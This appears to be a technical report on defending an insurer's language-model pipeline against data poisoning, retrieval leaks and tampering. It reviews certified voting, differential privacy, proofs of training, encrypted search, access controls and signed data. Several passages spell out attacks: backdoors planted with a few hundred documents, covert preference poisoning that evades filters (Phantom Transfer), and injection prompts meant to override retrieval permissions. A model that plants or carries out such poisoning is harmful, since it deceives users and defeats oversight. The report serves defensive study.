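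Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean records to answer a question correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a set of N. They proved this for several simplified problems but not in general. For the insurer's 50,000 claims, the limit would be around 500 poisoned records for a question that takes 100 examples to learn, and around 10 for one that takes 5,000. Questions about rare types of claim are probably closer to the second case, because only a large sample would include more than a few of them.

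The voting rule also pessimistically assumes that one bad record can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote. In one test on the same photographs, ten parts with this calculation tolerated 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 parts under the old rule. The result covers only changed labels, and the main calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, an idealisation that makes the mathematics manageable.

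Voting is much less suited to large language models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens that trained Souly's largest model into 501 parts would give each smaller model about 519 million tokens, enough for about 26 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. The developer would replace one model with 501 models, each one five-hundredth the size, and would have to run all of them to produce each token.

Text also gives the voting models more ways to disagree. Two sound models may begin the same advice with "You" and "To", which splits the vote although nothing is wrong. Each token the vote selects then affects all the later votes. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore also ask the narrower question of how many records an attacker would have to change to make the vote produce one particular harmful word.

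Suppose 100 models vote on an agent's next action, with 45 for "email", 40 for "call" and 15 for "transfer". The margin between the first two is 5, so the ordinary rule tolerates only two insertions. But an attacker needs 19 insertions to make the harmful action, "transfer", win, taking 12 votes from "email" and 7 from "call" to leave them with 33 each against 34. The guarantee against "transfer" therefore covers up to 18 insertions.

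Ghitu and Wicker applied this to fine-tuning and related later training, and could certify an agent's choice of tools against attackers who modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with real backdoor attacks, splitting and voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running so many models at once is still slow. If the models all start from the same pretrained weights, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records, because a backdoor in those weights would reach every model.

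### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record by adding randomness to training. A training procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one inserted or deleted record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means a stricter limit. Developers commonly enforce the limit by capping how far each record can move the weights in an update and then adding random noise.

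Differential privacy was designed to protect privacy, but it also limits poisoning. Each record an attacker inserts can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k records can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

| ε | Largest factor for 1 record | Largest factor for 250 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 72 billion |
| 1 | 2.72 | about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

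The outcome could be that the trained model tells customers they have ninety days to report storm damage. If clean training would produce such a model once in 10,000 runs, then 250 planted records at ε = 0.01 can raise the chance to no more than 0.12%. If clean training would produce it once in ten runs, the bound is 122%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The bound is therefore most useful against behaviour that clean training almost never produces, such as a backdoor. At ε = 1, the bound for 250 records is too loose to be useful against any behaviour.

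The same ε = 1 protects a single claimant fairly well. Suppose someone who knows all the other records thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular claimant's record was in the training data. Under differential privacy, they cannot justifiably raise that estimate above about 2.7%, however closely they examine the finished model. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy while having no useful guarantee against poisoning.

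Neural networks trained with added noise usually meet a weaker definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This weakens the guarantee against poisoning more than the size of δ suggests, because the extra term grows with each record the attacker adds. With 250 records and ε = 0.01, it reaches about 1,113δ. If δ is one in 100,000, that adds 1.1 percentage points to the bound, roughly nine times the 0.12% in the example above.

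Unlike the voting guarantee, this one applies directly to models that write text, because S can be any set of outcomes. But achieving an ε of 0.01 requires so much noise that a language model would normally learn far less from its data.

### Proving which data a model learned from

The insurer's provider could accept a fine-tuning file with a signed root and then train on different data. To rule this out, the provider can publish a commitment to the data and later prove that the model came from that data. A commitment is a short value, such as a hash-tree root, that fixes the data without revealing it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the person checking the proof learns nothing else about the data or the weights. *ZKBoost* (2026), which does this for models built from decision trees, requires that an honest trainer can always produce a valid proof and that anyone who produces one knows a suitable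 dataset and a model derived from it.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. To check that C = AB, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² multiplications instead of about n³. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random checks to values that the trainer has committed to but keeps hidden.

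Producing the proof takes a lot of computing resources because the trainer has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights involves allocating about 2.9 terabytes of graphics-processor memory in total, one layer at a time.

Early systems proved every training step of small models. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one of them, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion weights by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the insurer's file took 1,000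 steps of 50 examples, proving one pass through it would take 69 hours at the slower rate.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step for proofs tied to a hash tree of permitted data. The paper does not give the model's size, so the speed is hard to compare with Liao's.

Two other approaches save work by proving less. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) tie a model with 8 billion weights to a signed dataset without proving the training steps. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model was exposed to that dataset, which does not rule out exposure to other data. Liang's team proves nothing about the training data. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on it. The score is hard to fake because the trainer cannot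 change the model after seeing the text. However, a backdoor would affect the score only if the auditor's text contained the trigger.

Sampling reduces the compute needed to check training itself. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record fingerprints of the data and weights at every update in a signed chain, then replay a random 1% of the updates to see whether they give the recorded result. If replay were the only check, m dishonest updates would go undetected with probability 0.99^m. A trainer who added one undeclared document to each of 250 updates would go undetected about 8% of the time. Putting the same documents into ten updates would raise that to 90%, but Souly's team found that a backdoor needs more examples when many of them share a batch.

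The method added at most 19% to training time for a model with 2 billion weights. It can also show that a particular record was not used. The fast version depends on a disguised checking program that runs on the trainer's computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or modify it. A determined trainer could try to do so, which makes this assumption a weaker basis than the cryptographic assumptions behind a full proof.

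| System | What it proves | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every training step | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Each LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Namazi and colleagues | A link between a model and a signed dataset | 8 billion | Under a second per proof |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |
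| Liu and Sharma | That sampled updates match the declared training | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |

Nobody has proved a full pretraining run of a frontier model. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that existing zero-knowledge systems also check a simplified version of the arithmetic instead of the rounding that graphics processors perform. In their design, the developer publishes the root of the dataset before training, commits to intermediate results during training and proves randomly chosen steps on demand. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights and that a working prototype would take about three years. The system does not exist yet, and the researchers list thirteen unsolved problems.

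Even a perfect proof of training would leave the contractor's backdoor in place. If the 100 bad examples were in the committed file, the provider would correctly prove that it had trained on them. A proof also can't show where the records came from. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that nobody can tell from querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data. They also consider it very hard, without knowing what to look for, to verify that a developer has disclosed all its training data. A proof that covers every training step would help verify disclosure, but for large models such proofs so far cover only fine-tuning.

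### Searching encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects a stored database from a thief, but the owner has to decrypt the embeddings to search them. Homomorphic encryption allows some calculations on data that stays encrypted. Namazi and colleagues call it prohibitively slow for complex models, but comparing embeddings is far simpler than running a model.

E(x) denotes the encrypted form of a number x. In an additive scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, so E(x) · E(y) = E(x + y), and E(x)^c = E(cx) for any unencrypted whole number c. If a search service holds an encrypted embedding, E(3) and E(4), and receives the query (2, 1), it computes E(3)² · E(4)¹ = E(2·3 + 1·4) = E(10). This is the encrypted dot product of the two vectors, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1. The service never sees the 3, the 4 or the 10, and only the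 insurer can decrypt the score. Real embeddings contain fractions, which the software first scales and rounds to whole numbers.

In this version the service sees the query. Hiding both the query and the stored embeddings requires a scheme that can also multiply two encrypted numbers, which is slower. Ranking is harder still, because the service cannot see which score is highest. It can either send all 200,000 encrypted scores back for the insurer to decrypt and sort, or compare them in encrypted form, which takes much more computation.

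The insurer then has to fetch the records it wants, and the service can see which ones it fetches even if it cannot read them. This access pattern can reveal what the records are about. If requests for record 4,071 jump the morning after a storm, that record is probably about storm damage. Records that the insurer often fetches together are probably about related subjects. An observer who knows roughly how often customers ask about each topic can match the most frequently fetched records to the most common topics.

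Private information retrieval lets the insurer fetch a record without the service learning which one. The insurer sends one encrypted number per record, E(1) for the record it wants and E(0) for each of the others. The service raises each encrypted number to the power of the corresponding record, treated as a large number, and multiplies the results. The product is an encrypted sum to which every unwanted record contributes zero, so the insurer decrypts it to get the record it wanted. In this basic form, the service has to process the whole database for every request, because it could skip a record only if it knew the insurer did not want it. The service still sees the number and timing of requests, unless the insurer also sends dummy requests.

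A faster alternative is to transform the embeddings while preserving the distances between them, so ordinary search software still works. But a thief can then see which passages are similar without decrypting anything. Jha's translation method relied on this kind of structure, so it might work on transformed embeddings too.

Encryption also does not prevent manipulation. Many homomorphic schemes use a public key, which lets anyone encrypt a planted embedding, and a service can alter encrypted numbers without reading them. The insurer would still need signatures to detect such changes. It would also need access controls, because its assistant has to decrypt the passages before giving them to the language model.

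## Tests of access limits, encryption, signatures and version history

The insurer needs access controls even if it encrypts its stores. Researchers have measured how much overhead several controls add and how well permissions keep forbidden passages out of a prompt. The evidence for older controls, such as separate roles and expiring keys, comes mostly from security incidents.

### Roles and access tokens

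A role is a set of permissions that an administrator gives to a person or a program. The most useful division is between reading and writing. The insurer's assistant only searches the vector database, so its account needs no write permission. The indexing software needs to write to the database but only read the bucket. With these limits, a thief who steals the assistant's password can copy passages but can't add false ones, just as the attacker with Cursor's key could copy agent traces but not poison them.

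An access token is a temporary credential, unrelated to the text tokens that a language model processes. A program proves its identity to the storage service and receives a token with a fixed scope and expiry time, like the one in Microsoft's link. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. The thieves in Dragos's experiment tried some stolen keys within hours, by which time most such tokens would have expired. Scope matters as much as lifetime. If Microsoft's researchers had limited their link to the folder of image models, it would not have opened the rest of the account.

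Short token lifetimes help little against an intruder who controls the program that requests the tokens, since it can request a new one every hour. Roles also don't stop people from misusing permissions they need for their work. The insurer's contractor, for example, has to submit training examples and could submit bad ones. The insurer can at least limit the contractor's write access to an inbox folder. The data team then checks the examples before copying them into the fine-tuning file.

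### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files from someone who steals the disk or buys it second-hand. It does not stop an intruder with valid credentials, because the storage service holds the key and decrypts a file for every request that passes the permission check. An owner can keep the key in a separate service with its own permissions, so that a stolen bucket password alone is not enough to read the files. But any program that uses the data needs both permissions, so an intruder who takes over that program gets both.

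Encryption in transit protects data from eavesdroppers as it moves between machines. NSA and its partners recommend AES-256, a standard cipher, for both stored and moving data. They also want data protected during processing, when it normally sits readable in a computer's memory. Trusted hardware does this by encrypting the memory with keys that the computer's owner does not have. It also produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, which a customer can check before sending data. These protections could stop a cloud company's administrator from reading prompts, but not an intruder who gets into the software running inside the protected area.

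Two studies measured how much this slows a language model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on one graphics processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used the newer B200 processor and several software settings.

| Test | Processors | Throughput lost |
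|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion weights (Wang and colleagues) | One H100 | 15.0% |
| Model with 30 billion weights (Wang and colleagues) | One H100 | 17.5% |
| Answering, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Answering, adjusted software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Answering, adjusted software (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Training (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

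Wang's team reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, protected speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Users would also wait 22% longer for the first word with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger.

The software settings matter so much because the main processor has to encrypt each instruction it sends to the graphics processor, which raises the time per instruction from about 3 to 16 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sends about 181 instructions for each step of generating text. Protection made each step 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the program recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them together. Training slows down more because the processors constantly exchange data, all of which the hardware has to encrypt.

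Neither study tested whether the protection withstands an attack. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from low figures, although they published the high ones too.

Searching encrypted embeddings is much slower. In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki and Bratina (2026) searched a billion image embeddings with encrypted queries. A search took about 6 seconds and put the right image in the top ten 90% of the time. A faster setting took 1.8 seconds and succeeded 78% of the time. Their system hides the query from the search service, but not the stored data. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) describes another system, Compass, that hides the data, the query and the pattern of access, and takes about 1.3 seconds to search 8.84 million passages.

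The network can account for nearly all the delay. In a test of *MESS* (2026), which searches deliberately distorted embeddings, the server needed less than 7 milliseconds, but sending the encrypted candidates over a long-distance connection took 6 seconds. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) avoids ranking encrypted scores by accepting every passage that scores above a threshold. In its test, this cut the time from about four and a half hours to 17.5 minutes, which is still much slower than ordinary search.

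Faster encryption schemes often reveal which records the service returns together. In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to infer the topics of encrypted records when they already knew 1% of them. Their accuracy was 84.3% on the easiest dataset and 27.8% on the hardest.

### Version history and write-once storage

A store with version history keeps the old copy whenever someone overwrites or deletes a file. If someone changes the insurer's storm deadline from thirty days to three, staff can find the change, see which account made it and restore the earlier text. Most other controls try to prevent such damage rather than repair it. Version history cannot undo a leak, and may make one worse, because a thief with access to old versions can read letters the insurer thought it had deleted.

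An intruder with administrator rights could delete the version history too. Write-once storage stops this by preventing anyone from changing or deleting data until a set date. The NSA and its partners recommend, where feasible, a signed database that only accepts additions and stores each update as a new entry. They acknowledge that some old material may still have to be deleted. One solution is to encrypt each claimant's files with a separate key kept outside the write-once store. Destroying that key makes the files unreadable without altering them.

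The version history has to go back further than the time it takes to notice a problem. Suppose someone adds a false example to the fine-tuning file just after the January training run. The example reaches the model in the July run, and staff might notice wrong answers in September, eight months after the change. A 30-day history would no longer include the file as it was before the change. If the file's 50,000 examples average 2 kilobytes each, it takes up 100 megabytes, and daily full copies for a year take up 36.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

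The insurer would still need the provider to retrain the model after restoring the fine-tuning file. If it restored a handbook page in the bucket, it would also have to correct the passages that the indexing software had copied into the vector database. Staff should restore individual records where they can, because returning the whole database to last month's version would discard a month of genuine letters.

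### Isolated dataset loaders

A dataset can carry malicious code, as one did in the Hugging Face intrusion. An operator can contain the damage by opening each dataset on a temporary virtual machine that holds no keys, has no network connection and can write only to one output folder. Another program then collects the output and deletes the machine. On such a machine, the code used against Hugging Face would have found no credentials and had no route to other servers.

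Isolation does not stop false records, which pass through as ordinary output, or an attacker who finds a flaw in the isolation software. Accepting only formats that cannot include programs reduces the risk further, but these formats are not automatically safe. One of the two weaknesses at Hugging Face was in how the software interpreted a configuration file.

The insurer should treat claim letters the same way, since its indexing software opens files from strangers every night. Opening each letter on its own temporary machine takes more computing time than using one machine per night, but it prevents a malicious letter from altering the text of the other letters in the batch.

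### Permissions carried into retrieval

Similarity search returns passages regardless of who is asking. To respect permissions, the software has to label each passage with who may read it and check that label against the identity of the person asking. Checking against the assistant's own account would not work, because that account can read everything.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested such a check with three invented departments that shared a database of 300 documents. They sent 300 questions from users in one department about another department's documents. Without the check, 98% to 100% of the questions retrieved a forbidden passage. With it, none did. They also tried 90 questions containing instructions meant to override the rules. Without the check, 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden passages. With it, none did, because the check depends on the user's identity,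 which the wording of a question cannot change. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds.

Arceo and Narsing work for Red Hat and tested software they help develop, but *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports similar results for agents' saved memory. Search without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts, while two designs that checked permissions before ranking put none into 200,000. A correct check always excludes forbidden items, so these tests mainly confirm that the programmers implemented it correctly.

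The software can apply the access check before or after the search. Suppose a customer asks about her roof claim, and ten of the insurer's 200,000 passages come from her letters. If the software fetches the 25 closest passages and then removes the ones she isn't allowed to read, it may have nothing left, because all 25 may come from other people's roof claims. If it searches only the passages she is allowed to read, it finds her letters.

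Arceo and Narsing measured this loss by counting how many of the five best permitted passages survived when filtering came after the search. All of them survived in a collection of 100 passages, but 10% did in one of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. The share was exactly inversely proportional to the collection's size, which suggests an unusually hard test, perhaps because the departments' artificial embeddings were nearly identical. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found no loss, but its test had only eight competing items and its search fetched twenty. The insurer's large collection of similar letters is probably closer to Arceo and Narsing's test.

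Researchers also disagree about whether filtering afterwards leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, while the other two tests found no forbidden passages in the final prompt. The researchers may have counted leaks at different points. Forbidden passages leave the database before the software discards them, so they can end up in a log or reach the model if the filter fails.

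*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of a claims officer who may open one claim but not the next. It considers filtering after the search insufficient on its own, so it combines labels checked during the search with a second check afterwards, and keeps the most sensitive documents in a separate collection. Separate collections isolate data best, but their number grows quickly if many groups have different rights. *HONEYBEE* (2025) divides a database according to the overlap between roles, and its queries ran up to six times as fast as queries that used a database's built-in permission check on each row.

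The check also belongs in the database itself. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that when an agent has n tools that read m tables, programmers can forget a filter in up to n × m places. With six tools and eight tables, that is 48 places. Each omission silently returns another customer's data. If the agent's account can read only prepared extracts limited to one customer, a tool without a filter cannot reach other customers' data.

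A language model is a poor substitute for a fixed rule in deciding who can access a document. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to judge whether a person's role allowed access, and the model was right 85% of the time. But fixed rules depend on correct labels. If someone labels a medical report as a policy document, the system will show it to anyone who asks a relevant question.

Permissions also limit retrieval poisoning, although these studies did not test this. If the indexing software labels the letter that states a ninety-day deadline as readable only by its sender and the staff handling the sender's claim, the letter cannot mislead other customers. It could still mislead those staff, and a false line in the shared handbook would reach everyone. Labels on passages also don't restrict what the model learned in fine-tuning.

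### Signed datasets and Sentry

Large signed datasets are hard to check without slowing training. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check onto the graphics processor and runs it as each batch of records arrives.

Training programs shuffle their records, and the root of an ordinary hash tree depends on their order. Sentry instead turns each record x into a list of numbers h(x) and adds the lists together:

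H = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(x_N) (mod q).

The total H does not depend on the order of the records, but it changes if someone alters one. The dataset's publisher signs H, and the training program compares its own total with the signed one. If the data comes from several publishers, Sentry keeps a separate total for each.

With 32 records per batch, Sentry's checks took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images and 5% for a set of short texts. The same checks on an ordinary processor took 41% and 76%. If the other work takes equally long either way, Sentry lengthens data preparation by about 15% for images and 5% for text, while checking on an ordinary processor lengthens it by 69% for images and more than quadruples it for text. Training as a whole may slow down less, because a computer can prepare one batch while the model trains on another.

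Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on only 50,000 tiny images and about 40,000 texts, so they have not shown how it performs on a pretraining corpus. The total is also complete only after the last batch, so if the comparison fails, the model has already trained on the altered data and the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint.

The insurer's file is small enough to check before training starts. Gan and Ghodsi took up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor. At that speed, 100 megabytes would take about 0.3 seconds. Sentry is more useful for data too large to read twice, or for files that someone might alter between the check and the training run.

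### Signed embeddings

No vector database in Wanger's survey has a built-in way to prove where an embedding came from or to detect unusual embeddings as they arrive. The products differ more in their access logs.

| Product | Logins and roles | Log of who accessed what |
|---|---|---|
| Pinecone, Weaviate | Yes | Yes |
| Qdrant, Milvus | Yes | Available, but off by default |
| Chroma | Yes | No |
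| pgvector | From the database it extends | From the database it extends |
| FAISS, a software library | Left to the surrounding program | Left to the surrounding program |

A "yes" for logins means only that the product supports them. Orca Security warns that many vector databases come with logins turned off, as Chroma does.

Wanger proposes a signing scheme called VectorPin to fill the gap. When the indexing software computes an embedding, it signs a short record containing a hash of the passage, a hash of the embedding, the name of the embedding model and the time. The assistant's software checks the signature before using the passage. If it also rejects unsigned records, an attacker who can write to the database but lacks the signing key cannot get it to accept an altered or added embedding. That would block the planted vectors in Li's experiments, but not the ninety-day letter, because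 the indexing software would sign it like any other document.

An attacker could still copy a signed record from one collection to another unless the signature also covers the record's identity, which is optional. Each record has its own signature, so deleting a record leaves no invalid signature behind. The insurer can detect deletions by also signing a hash tree of the whole collection.

According to ThirdKey's *VectorPin* documentation, a laptop takes 35 microseconds to sign an embedding of 3,072 numbers and 79 microseconds to check one in the slower of two versions. At those speeds, signing the insurer's 200,000 passages would take 7 seconds, and checking five passages for a question would take 0.4 milliseconds. These are the maker's own figures, but even if the true times were ten times longer, it would matter little. Upkeep may be a greater burden than computing time, because ThirdKey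 labels the software an early release and VectorPin has already moved to a second, incompatible format.

### The insurer's plan

The insurer cannot install every control at once, and the one that removes the most risk need not come first. Suppose one control prevents €1,000 of expected loss a day and takes one day to install, and another prevents €5,000 a day and takes 20 days. Installing the quicker one first results in €106,000 of expected losses before both are running, compared with €121,000 in the reverse order. If the losses are independent, the insurer minimizes the total by installing controls in order of risk removed per day of work, starting with the highest.

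The insurer has no such figures for its own systems, so the efforts below are rough guesses and the order is a judgement.

| Order | Control | Effort | What it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn on logins and close the database and bucket to the public internet | Hours | Strangers reading or writing |
| 2 | Remove claim letters from the collection that customers' questions search | A day | Customers seeing each other's claims |
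| 3 | Turn on access logs, version history and write-once copies | A day or two | Changes that nobody can trace or reverse |
| 4 | Separate reading from writing and replace permanent keys with expiring tokens | Two weeks | Broad damage from one stolen key |
| 5 | Label passages by claim and check permissions during the search | Several weeks | Staff seeing claims outside their work |
| 6 | Open incoming letters on isolated machines | Several weeks | Malicious files taking over the indexing software |
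| 7 | Sign the fine-tuning file and the embeddings | Several weeks | Edits by accounts that can write but not sign |

Logins come first because exploiting an open database takes no skill, and Orca Security also calls them the most effective single step. Removing the letters from customers' searches comes next because a customer's ordinary question can cause a leak, even without an attacker. Customers then can't ask about their own letters until the insurer completes the fifth step. Logs and old versions come early because nobody can create them after an intrusion.

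Narrowing roles comes before isolation partly because it removes valuable keys from the machine that opens the letters, so a malicious file could steal less. Signatures come last because they add little while the same account can both write and sign. If the insurer worried more about the contractor's batches than about its own staff, it could sign the fine-tuning file earlier, which is much easier than signing embeddings.

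Encryption at rest and in transit should already be on, since cloud services usually provide both. The plan leaves out trusted hardware and encrypted search because they protect mainly against the company that runs the machines, and the insurer is more likely to leak data through its own assistant and accounts. An insurer that sent its embeddings to a search company it didn't trust would have reason to add these protections.

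### What a controlled trial would look like

One objection to this order is that it rests mostly on incidents. The Microsoft case shows that a broad, long-lived token preceded an exposure, but not how many organisations use such tokens without harm. Comparing companies that issue narrow tokens with those that don't would not isolate the effect of the tokens, because the first group may also have better security staff. The measurements of retrieval permissions and signatures establish that the mechanisms work and how much overhead they add, but do not show that organisations using them suffer fewer leaks.

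Nobody needs a trial to establish that a storage service refuses an expired token, but it is uncertain how people respond to tokens that expire. For instance, staff tired of renewing them might start to issue tokens that last for decades, and someone at Microsoft has issued one that long.

A cloud company could test this by randomly assigning customers' accounts to a one-hour default for new tokens or to the existing default. It would place canary tokens in both groups' stores and count the accounts in which an intruder used one within a year. If the control halved the rate from 2% to 1%, the number of accounts needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would be about

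n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

No single insurer could run a trial of that size, but a large cloud company could. Because denying some customers a basic protection such as logins would be unethical, the company could introduce such protections to all accounts in a random order and compare the accounts that already have them with those still waiting.

A test of version history would need a different outcome measure, because canary tokens detect reading and not alteration. Hired testers could make harmless changes to copies of real systems, half of which have version history and logs, and measure what share of the changes the staff find and how long the staff take to restore the correct records. The staff should not know when the changes will come, since people who expect a test look harder than usual.

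## Tests of methods for finding and removing manipulated records

Version history can restore a clean record only after someone has noticed the bad one. In published tests, detection methods catch most manipulated records that look unusual, but do much worse when the attacker has avoided the signs they check for.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector flags 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A developer runs it on 10 million documents, 250 of which are planted. That number was enough to create a backdoor in Souly's pretraining experiments. The detector flags about 248 planted documents and about 100,000 good ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is planted. Reviewing every flagged document for one minute would take a person about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year.

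The developer could instead delete everything flagged without reading it. That would remove 1% of the good data and leave two or three planted documents, far fewer than the 100 that were too few to create a backdoor in the same experiments. The loss matters more if the false alarms are mostly in one kind of text, as when one of the ordinary quality filters used in curation wrongly flagged mainly technical documentation.

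The insurer's fine-tuning file is easier to check. If the contractor had put 100 backdoor examples among its 50,000, the same detector would flag 99 bad examples and 499 good ones, and the data team could read all 598 in about ten hours. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the likely number of bad records. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting the defence would use in practice.

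### Checking data before or during training

Outlier detection assumes that planted records are few and differ from the rest. A simple version compares each word's frequency with its frequency in a trusted dataset, which quickly exposes a strange trigger word. Other versions represent each record as a list of numbers, either an embedding or the internal values (activations) that a model computes while processing the record. Activation clustering sorts these lists into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the lists vary most and flags the records furthest out along it, because planted records that share an unusual feature tend to lie there.

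A language model can also check the records, for example by reading a sample of the file, listing suspicious themes and then flagging every record that matches one. Unlike a word count, it can recognise a harmful idea expressed in ordinary words, but it has to read every record and may miss themes that were not in the sample.

Developers can also train models on different subsets of the data and compare them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, class training on subsets as a training-time defence. Voting among such models can guarantee robustness, and their disagreements can help locate bad records. If several models that were not trained on a recording all classify it as a truck, but its label is "car", someone should check the label.

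A random split is less useful for finding a backdoor. Dividing 250 planted documents between two models gives each about 125, so probably both models learn the backdoor or neither does, and comparing them would not reveal it. The insurer would do better to split its file by author and train one model without the contractor's examples. Even then, the two models would differ visibly only if a test question contained the trigger.

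### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defences against poisoned data that contains nothing conspicuous. Their fine-tuning datasets used 52,000 ordinary requests and appeared only to teach short answers, but they also taught models to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. After applying a defence to the data, the researchers fine-tuned a model on what remained and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never gave the answer that the poisoned data promoted.

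The researchers tested 11 treatments of the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some defenders had unrealistic advantages. For example, a language-model judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The table shows how often two of the models still named the target.

| Target | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, every answer reworded | GPT-4.1 Mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 Mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 Mini, every answer reworded |
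|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judges and word counts flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Without inside knowledge, they flagged 3.6% to 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they could hardly distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in an older dataset with a conspicuous trigger.

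No defence that Draganov and colleagues tested worked reliably across targets. Rewording cut the Reagan effect in GPT-4.1 Mini by more than two-thirds, although the preference for the United Kingdom rose. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal, which understates the Reagan result. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples eliminated the Stalin effect in the same model but not the other three effects.

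The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so methods that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority for comparison. The effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, which was not true of the backdoors in Souly's experiments. In smaller tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A contractor who wrote a few thousand of the insurer's 50,000 examples would therefore probably have little effect with this attack, but one who wrote the whole file might succeed.

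### Auditing the trained model

An auditor can look for unwanted behaviour in the model even if the data looks clean. When Draganov's team directly questioned models with the pro-Reagan preference, a language-model judge flagged a problem in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on models that showed their preference only after a trigger.

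Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed a more systematic audit in *Localize-and-Detect* for poisoning that affects one task and needs no trigger. They fine-tuned 216 models, half based on an 8-billion-weight Llama and half on a 7-billion-weight Qwen. They trained each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, which taught it to insert certain content whenever it did a particular task, such as writing a verse. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content but can query both the fine-tuned model and the original.

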